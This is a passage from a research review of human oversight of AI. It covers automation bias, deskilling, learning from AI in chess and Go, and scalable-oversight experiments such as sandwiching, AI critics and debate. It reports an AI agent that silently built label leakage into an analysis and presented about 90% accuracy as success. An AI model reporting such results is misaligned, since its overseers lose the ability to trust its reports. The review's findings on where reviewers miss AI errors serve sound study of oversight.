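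The extra attention made little difference to accuracy. Recruiters made the right decision about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage on a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but even that was borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself. Recruiters using it would therefore have done better by accepting every recommendation.

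People can also make mistakes even when they look carefully, because the AI's answer affects how they interpret what they see. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020), 47 medical students and new doctors thought aloud as they decided whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a serious lung condition. Each participant judged one case without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The cases were clear, and the lung scans always pointed to the right diagnosis. Participants were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice.

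Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer, so at least 12 abandoned a correct diagnosis. Some decided that the AI knew better. One listed several signs of COPD, saw that the AI had ruled it out, and settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed to fit both views. Psychologists call this anchoring, where an answer people have already seen pulls their judgment towards it.

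These participants had reason to trust the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 90% accurate. If that had been true and its errors had been independent of theirs, the AI would have been right in about 73% of the cases where they disagreed with it.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Most of these experiments include far more errors than a good AI would make in ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer checks 30 cases a day, notices half of the AI's errors and wrongly objects to 2% of its correct answers.

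| AI's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | How often the reviewer meets one | Share of the reviewer's objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | Nine a day | 91% |
| 10% | 100 | Three a day | 74% |
| 1% | 10 | One every three days or so | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1 | One every 33 days | 2% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, four out of five objections are mistaken. A reviewer who gets feedback will learn that objecting is usually a mistake, but without feedback they won't learn what the AI's errors look like.

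In practice, the reviewer would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors as they became rarer. Jussupow and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became less vigilant when a system usually performed well. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan when the share of cancers in their reading list changes.

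The remaining errors are also likely to be subtler, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check.

### How much experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans, after seeing a suggested rating that they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

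| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience offered substantial protection, reducing the drop in accuracy from about 60 percentage points to 37, but radiologists with more than 15 years of experience still got most of the misleading cases wrong on average. All the radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. The figure for the most experienced group also comes from only five people.

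Confidence may explain part of the difference between the groups, since radiologists who trust the AI much more than themselves are likely to defer to it. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own rating skills a two.

*Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Participants also had an unusually good chance of becoming suspicious because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 errors.

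*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience protected readers from the AI's mistakes. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated the false-alarm scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI's finding, but in only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% either way. Each group contributed only 30 such readings.

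False alarms may be the easiest errors for an expert to catch, because the AI points to the exact spot that needs a second look, whereas a miss gives the expert no such clue. The extra protection that Dratsch and colleagues report for experienced readers is also clearest when the AI's rating was too high. Neither experiment is good evidence that experts notice what an AI has missed.

Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience. When the AI's advice was wrong, they were not significantly more accurate than the novices. They examined the evidence more thoroughly, but also more often settled on a diagnosis that fitted both the AI's advice and their own opinion. With only 12 radiologists, the experiment could have been too small to detect a benefit of experience.

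Wrong advice from a chatbot also misled doctors who had trained in using AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3%, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each.

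Participants in the ChatGPT trial didn't have to use the AI, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial's main results combine doctors of all levels, so they can't show how much experience protected doctors from flawed advice. The trial also compared flawed advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better with no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which wrong advice did make 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

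### A flaw that most of its authors missed

The researchers in these trials chose the errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) instead studied an error that an AI agent makes by itself. The researchers gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company 30 minutes to do a data science assignment with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company had used the assignment in hiring, where candidates had several days but no AI. The researchers classed eight of the participants as experts, based on their self-reported experience and confidence in data science.

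Participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left, a gap mentioned in the instructions. They therefore had to invent a reasonable substitute, such as a pattern of behaviour that might come before a resignation.

In the researchers' own tests, an agent given the whole assignment in one prompt created the substitute labels from the same variables it then used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then predicts who is likely to leave from their working hours. Its predictions will match the labels almost perfectly, whether or not those people actually leave. Data scientists call this label leakage. The agent reported accuracy of about 90% or more, which looked like success.

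Of the 20 notebooks, the documents in which participants combined code, results and explanation, 15 contained a trained model and so could have had the flaw. It appeared in 11 of them, and none of those 11 participants noticed. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, recognized or deliberately avoided the problem. Among those who trained a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices missed the flaw, a difference that could easily be chance.

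The experts scrutinized the work more than the novices did, more often exploring the data first, breaking the task into steps and challenging the agent's choices. On questions about their own work, the experts averaged 51% and the novices 22%. But only two of the eight experts finished a working model with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. Participants who understood their work best had completed about 30% of the assignment on average, and the rest had completed 76%. One data scientist answered every question correctly but had finished only an eighth of the assignment, so a manager who judged people by how much they had finished would have ranked this person near the bottom.

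Expertise didn't help people who handed the work to the AI. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them delegated everything to three more agents, read none of their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Two novices had the AI check its own work and finished the whole assignment, but neither found the leakage.

Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results at the end (a correlation of 0.68), but graders rated their work no higher. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to how good their work was. The finished notebooks could be as misleading as the consultants' reports in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which read better when the consultants used AI, even if their recommendation was wrong.

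People seem to be bad at comparing a claim with its evidence even when no AI is advising them, so automation bias probably isn't the whole explanation. When participants later reviewed another notebook without AI, 70% caught one error that was visible in the text. But nobody noticed that the correlation in the notebook was almost zero, while the text beside it described what a negative correlation would mean.

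Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating. They studied 20 people from one company doing one task, and nobody did the assignment without AI. Experts with several days might well have found the flaw. But the study shows that a competent person can work with an agent for half an hour and produce a convincing but meaningless analysis.

### Remedies and the opposite error

Two studies found no clear benefit from an obvious remedy, which is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Jussupow and colleagues tried this with 21 more novices, who ignored the AI much more often than the first group did. Their accuracy was not significantly different, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion didn't do better either.

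Making people stop and reflect might help, but recordings from Jussupow and colleagues' experiments suggest that what they reflect on matters. Some participants only reviewed their own reasoning. Others looked for reasons the AI might be wrong and imagined some, such as a badly rendered image. They were about as confident as people who had weighed both sides. A useful exercise would have to make people look for evidence against both their own view and the AI's.

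In the ChatGPT trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm. The trial had no untrained group, however, so the training may have reduced it. The training was also general, and learning how one particular tool fails might work better. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had some practice of this kind, because they got feedback on the first eight applications they judged with their AI, but at an error rate of 15% they would have seen about one AI mistake.

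Warnings about specific cases have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a coloured light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

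That is a useful gain, but it doesn't show that the doctors became better at finding errors, because the light showed them where to look. Planted errors may also make the warnings look better than they are. If the researchers changed an answer that ChatGPT had got right, other models would probably detect the error. They may be much less likely to detect a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they might make the same one.

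Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice. Designers could also show people the relevant evidence without the AI's verdict, which would at least keep the verdict from anchoring their judgment.

Any remedy that makes experts more suspicious can also make them reject good advice. Epocrates reports that aversion to algorithmic advice is strongest among people with a lot of expertise. The radiologists in Jussupow and colleagues' study ignored correct advice more often than the novices did. Past disappointment may contribute. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* reports that, according to a senior radiologist, many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software.

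In the clearest example, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters an AI that they knew was right more than 99% of the time, but they still made only about 85% of decisions correctly. They must have rejected good advice on about 15% of applications. The more experienced recruiters did slightly worse than the less experienced ones, at about 84% compared with 87%.

So a remedy has to be judged on all cases, not just those where the AI is wrong. In Jussupow and colleagues' experiment, novices were 14 points more accurate with correct advice than with none, and 22 points less accurate with wrong advice. At those rates, advice improves their overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. With a 90% accurate AI, they would score about 87%, above their unaided 77% but below the AI alone. This calculation also counts every error equally.

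### Testing experts on rare and subtle errors

A better test would follow experts for weeks while they used an AI they already knew. The researchers would randomly vary how often it was wrong, from perhaps one case in ten to one in a hundred. They should use mistakes that current models have made, in cases where something such as a biopsy or a court ruling later established the truth. In live work, the software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

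The researchers would need roughly 96 AI errors to estimate the share that experts catch, with a margin of about 10 percentage points. If the AI makes one error per hundred cases, 20 experts who each review 30 cases a day would need 16 working days to review the required 9,600 cases. Differences between experts would increase the number of cases needed.

The researchers should also count how often experts reject correct answers, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. A standard measure that accounts for both is

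*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct answers rejected),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An expert who catches 80% of errors and rejects 20% of correct answers has a *d*′ of about 1.7. So does one who catches 50% and rejects about 4.5%. If experts moved from the first pattern to the second as errors became rarer, they would have become more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling good answers from bad ones. If *d*′ fell, they would have stopped looking closely enough.

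To test whether the errors are too subtle for experts to detect, the researchers would give a separate group of experts small batches of the same cases and tell them that each batch contained an error. If this group found the errors and the experts doing ordinary work did not, the experts would have the skill but not be using it, and better warnings or working habits might help. If neither group found them, the errors would be too subtle for these experts, and paying closer attention would not be enough.

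## What happens to skill when the AI is taken away

People who check an AI's work need to tell good work from bad without its help. Using AI could weaken that skill, which researchers call deskilling, or stop learners from acquiring it. People could also learn from the AI and judge better on their own than before. Only a later test without AI can show which has happened.

### Endoscopists on the days without AI

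In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large intestine and searches the video for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that flags possible adenomas on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they had the AI only on some days (Scientific American), and on the days without it the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall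 is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall probably wasn't due to chance. If the AI caused all of the fall, about six in every 100 patients examined without it went home with adenomas that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate, which raises doubts about that explanation. Zhou cites a synthesis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI had helped the Polish doctors by the same proportion, and nothing else had changed, they would have found adenomas in about 34% of procedures.

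Perhaps the doctors had become worse at searching, and the AI only partly made up for it. But something else could have lowered detection on all days, such as healthier patients or busier clinics. The later months fell in a winter wave of COVID-19, which could have affected both. All four centres introduced the AI at about the same time, so the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI.

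Measured differences between the patients don't explain the fall. The later group included more men (45%, up from 38%), and men were more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower, equivalent to detection falling from 28.4% to about 21.5%, which is slightly more than the unadjusted fall.

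Zhou is more concerned about what the study didn't report. It isn't clear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. If doctors sometimes turned the AI on for patients they expected to have adenomas, the unaided group would have contained fewer such patients. The study also left out withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends examining the intestine while pulling the camera out, and doctors who hurry are likely to miss more.

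Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. Someone with 28 years' experience probably doesn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, but could get used to searching less thoroughly. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved over less of the screen when the AI was on. If this continued on days without AI, doctors would miss more adenomas, but they might recover quickly once they knew about the habit.

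It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers also had too few procedures per doctor to tell whether the best endoscopists got worse.

Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that deskilling makes AI look better than it is. In the second period, Polish doctors did better with AI than without it, but both rates were below their original rate. Earlier trials might have overstated AI's benefit in the same way if the doctors working without AI had already got used to having it. Zhou thinks this is hard to judge without knowing which doctors in those trials had used AI before. Introducing the AI at some clinics several months later than at others would be a much better test.

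There are also signs of deskilling outside medicine. Yao describes Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' case study of an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for.

### Learning something new with AI

Experienced people also have to learn new skills, and AI can interfere with that. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. A random half could ask an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

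The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. AI users weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's programs. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

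Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
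| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So the whole loss seems to come from people who let the AI write or repair their code. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, which gave participants little reason to stop and learn.

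An experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students provides better evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers decided who got which tool. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some students a chatbot that could supply answers and others an AI tutor that guided them through the problem. During practice, scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than in ordinary lessons. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor avoided that loss.

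AI can quickly affect effort. In trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who lost access to AI after about ten minutes did worse on arithmetic and reading problems, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so these people had probably become less willing to struggle with a problem. These results don't show whether that would wear off by the next day.

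Ordinary chatbots don't always impair learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Students who had used AI learned more, and they still did better on an unaided test a week later. Perhaps help with the writing left them more time to read. Shen and Tamkin's participants would have learned Trio by writing the code, whereas students can learn about a topic without drafting every sentence themselves.

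### Patent lawyers after three months

The patent-lawyer trial by Autor and colleagues is stronger evidence about experts, because it randomly assigned AI to practising professionals for months and then tested them without it. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the details. The 133 lawyers worked at 11 US firms that regularly handle Google's patents. Ninety got InFlow, an unreleased Google tool that could rewrite passages, add new ones, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 kept using their usual legal software.

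After about 10 days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings. Lawyers with InFlow scored 0.34 standard deviations higher the first time and 0.38 higher the second. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) Junior lawyers gained more than senior ones, as the levelling view predicts.

In the final task, all the lawyers had to correct an AI-written patent draft without using AI themselves. The draft contained many errors of substance and style. Patent lawyers often review each other's work like this, looking for mistakes such as the words "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Two attorneys from another firm graded each submission without knowing who had used InFlow.

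Lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher overall than those who hadn't, according to the newsletter The Signal. Among seniors, the difference was 0.45. If scores followed a normal curve, the average senior who had used AI would have done better than about two thirds of the seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used AI scored no higher on average, but they got more high scores and more low ones.

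These results are less certain than they sound. Only 91 lawyers did the final task. Of the 67 seniors, 45 had used AI and 22 had not, and the 24 juniors split 17 to seven. A rough margin of error, in standard deviations, is

1.96 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. That is about 0.5 for seniors, so their true gain could be close to zero or about twice the estimate, although adjusting for other differences between lawyers may narrow the range. For juniors the margin is about 0.9, so the trial could have missed a large gain or a large loss. Seven people are also too few to establish that AI made juniors' scores more spread out.

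In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor told Lichtenberg (2026) that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He explains that people need a basic understanding of a field before they can learn from the AI. Another possible reason is that seniors already spend much of their time reviewing drafts, and InFlow gave them more practice at it. Three months of reading AI-written text might also have taught them which mistakes an AI tends to make, which would help them supervise AI but wouldn't make them better at reviewing a colleague's draft.

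The trial was smaller than planned. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) describes a registered design with up to 350 participants, who would review drafts near the start as well as at the end. The published trial tested reviewing only at the end, so we can't see how much any lawyer improved. Google also paid for the study, built the tool and employed six of the seven authors. Outside lawyers did the grading blind, which makes that less worrying, but a repeat by researchers with no stake in the tool would be valuable.

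### Programmers who compete without AI

Yao's study covers a much longer period but has no random assignment. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Some of them also competed in the finals of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

Nobody recorded who used AI, so Yao infers it from how people practised. He looks for programmers who solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts for each problem they solve, and make fewer quick corrections. Someone who copies solutions from an AI would probably practise like this, but so might someone who had become more skilled or more careful. Yao's checks make that alternative less likely, but he can't verify that the pattern reflects AI use.

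Among users who had not reached the supervised finals, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved less. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points on average, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the finals, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. The difference in the link between the two groups is barely statistically significant, and it almost disappears under the most pessimistic assumption about users who dropped out of the analysis.

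The Codeforces rating is also an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because the site's contests are unsupervised and had no rule against AI until September 2024. Some people may have raised their ratings by using AI during contests, which would hide part of any loss of skill.

Scores from the supervised university finals don't have that problem. Among finalists who started competing after mid-2021, when AI coding tools began to spread, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern solved slightly more problems, about 0.12 more for each standard deviation of shift, compared with an average of 4.8. This could also be chance, and three teammates share each score.

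Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, eliminate people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving finalists who used it to practise better. He can't tell whether the prospect of a contest without AI makes people practise properly or just selects those who would have done so anyway. The apparent harm also disappears among stronger Codeforces users outside the finals, those whose ratings had reached 1,800 or more. So the study offers no good evidence that AI harmed the best programmers, and only weak evidence that it helped them.

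### Learning from machines in chess and Go

Chess players have trained with computers for decades but must play official games without them. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used the uneven spread of early chess computers to estimate their effect. The gain of roughly 11 rating points a year is easier to interpret with the standard formula for a player's expected score,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

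where *d* is the player's rating lead, a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. An 11-point lead over an otherwise equal opponent raises the expected score from 50% to 51.6%. Five years of such gains would raise it to about 58%.

Those computers mainly replaced human training partners. Players still had to find every move themselves before the computer responded. But players who trained with computers got less practice at exploiting typical human mistakes.

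Ratings at world-champion level stayed flat, but this is weak evidence about learning from a stronger machine, because the best players were still better than the early chess computers and had less to learn from them.

Go is a better test, because professionals suddenly had a much stronger player to learn from. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals were soon studying similar programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players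 also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

This measure, unlike a chess rating, can rise even if every player improves by the same amount. Professional Go players are already a small elite, and they play official games without AI, so the study is among the best evidence from any field that AI has raised the ceiling of unaided human judgment.

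Higher scores don't necessarily show better understanding, because a player who memorizes the program's opening moves will also score better. The study also compares time periods rather than randomly assigned groups, though a sudden improvement after decades of little change is hard to explain without AI. An improvement across all professionals doesn't prove that the few best players gained as much as the rest.

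Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, for ideas missing from human games, and found positions that illustrated each one. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions on their own. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new positions than on the first set.

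The experiment had only four participants and no comparison group that spent the same time practising without AlphaZero's answers. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected positions, which isn't the same as winning more games. Still, together with the evidence from Go, the experiment makes it likely that the very best players can learn from a machine stronger than they are.

### Why some people gained and others lost

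In Yao's model, skill comes only from a person's own effort, and AI can make that effort more productive. A simple version is

skill gained = hours of effort × skill gained per hour.

Suppose a student who would have spent ten hours working through problems spends only four because AI does the rest. The student will learn less than before unless the AI makes each of those four hours at least 2.5 times as instructive. A student who makes no effort will learn nothing, however good the AI is.

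This fits most of the results. Bastani and colleagues' tutor left the students to solve the problem, and a chess computer leaves its opponent to choose their own moves. The endoscopists' AI took over part of the searching, the skill that later seemed to weaken. ChatGPT did much of the technical work for BCG's consultants, and Wiles, Krayer and colleagues conclude in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* that the consultants' new abilities depended on continued access to it.

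Prior expertise seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. Senior patent lawyers improved, whereas in Shen and Tamkin's experiment AI users scored lower at every level of coding experience. Perhaps the lawyers learned more because they knew enough about patents to evaluate the AI's suggestions. The programmers knew how to code, but none of them knew Trio. If AI did weaken the Polish doctors' searching, even decades of experience in the task itself don't protect people who stop practicing it fully.

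Feedback probably matters too. A Go player finds out whether a move worked, can ask a program for a better one, and soon plays another opponent. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day, if at all. None of these studies randomly varied feedback by itself, so feedback is only a plausible reason for the difference between games and medicine.

Chess, Go and the programming finals also regularly test people without AI. These tests reward people for keeping their skills and show when those skills have declined. Yao reports that an MIT committee on AI in teaching recommends supervised exams for similar reasons, along with oral exams and portfolios. Supervision is important because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

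Working without AI from time to time may not be enough, however. The Polish doctors still did many colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate fell. They might have needed to know that they were finding less. Zhou's hospital tells its endoscopists their detection rates and withdrawal times, and helps those with low rates improve. A clinic that uses AI could separately report the figures for days without it, so doctors could see and correct a decline.

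## Experiments in which assisted people judge AI output

Amplified oversight requires people to judge work they couldn't have produced themselves. To test whether AI can help them, researchers pick questions that an AI answers better than the judges can, and give the judges some form of AI help. The researchers know the right answers but hide them until the judges have decided.

Researchers call the usual design sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people without medical training who want reliable medical advice from a language model. They can question the model however they like, but they can't ask a doctor or look anything up. Doctors grade the advice only at the end. If lay people succeed, experts might use the same methods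 to supervise an AI more capable than they are.

A method that is meant to catch an AI's honest mistakes has to beat simple acceptance of its answers, which many methods don't.

### Questioning a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest kind of help, a conversation with the AI. One small group answered exam questions from many specialist fields. Another answered questions about short stories, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. On the exam questions, people averaged 57% alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone reached at most 66%. On the story questions, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%.

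The results, which appear to show clear synergy, exclude one of the five participants in each group. Those two people had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the AI. Excluding them makes sense in a sandwiching experiment, which needs judges who know less than the AI, but it also removes the people who could have shown whether the AI helps the best performers.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest.

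A rough calculation supports this. Suppose people knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed among the four options on the others. They would score about 57% alone, as they did. The AI also scored 57% when asked each question directly. If people had copied it on every question they didn't know, they would have scored

43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 76%,

which is almost exactly what they achieved. The calculation assumes that people knew which answers they knew, and that the AI did equally well on both kinds of question. If so, they could have got the whole gain without ever judging whether the AI was right. This strategy stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows.

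Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban, and told them that the AI was right most of the time. Its initial answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked to the AI, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its initial answers. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

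In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted all of them. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

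### An AI that looks for mistakes

A critic is an AI that points out possible errors in another AI's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them. Other contractors then reviewed the code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. These reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

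CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors did. On a separate set of bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's code, contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped mainly by removing false complaints. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

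That is still a limited form of synergy. A critic can catch more bugs by making more comments, but more of those comments will be wrong. Contractors with CriticGPT balanced catching bugs and avoiding false complaints better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting tested. A complaint about one line is fairly easy to check, as is a false alarm on a medical scan, but people who mostly delete comments won't find the bugs that the critic missed.

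McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much the critiques helped reviewers find problems.

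The experiment provides little evidence about the best programmers. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models of the time. They also used short pieces of code, and an agent's changes to a large project would be much harder to review.

### Two AIs argue and a person decides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Debate should favour the truth if it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

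Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, to stand in for future AI. The debaters argued about a story the judge hadn't read. When GPT-4 replaced them, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found that debate did clearly better. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

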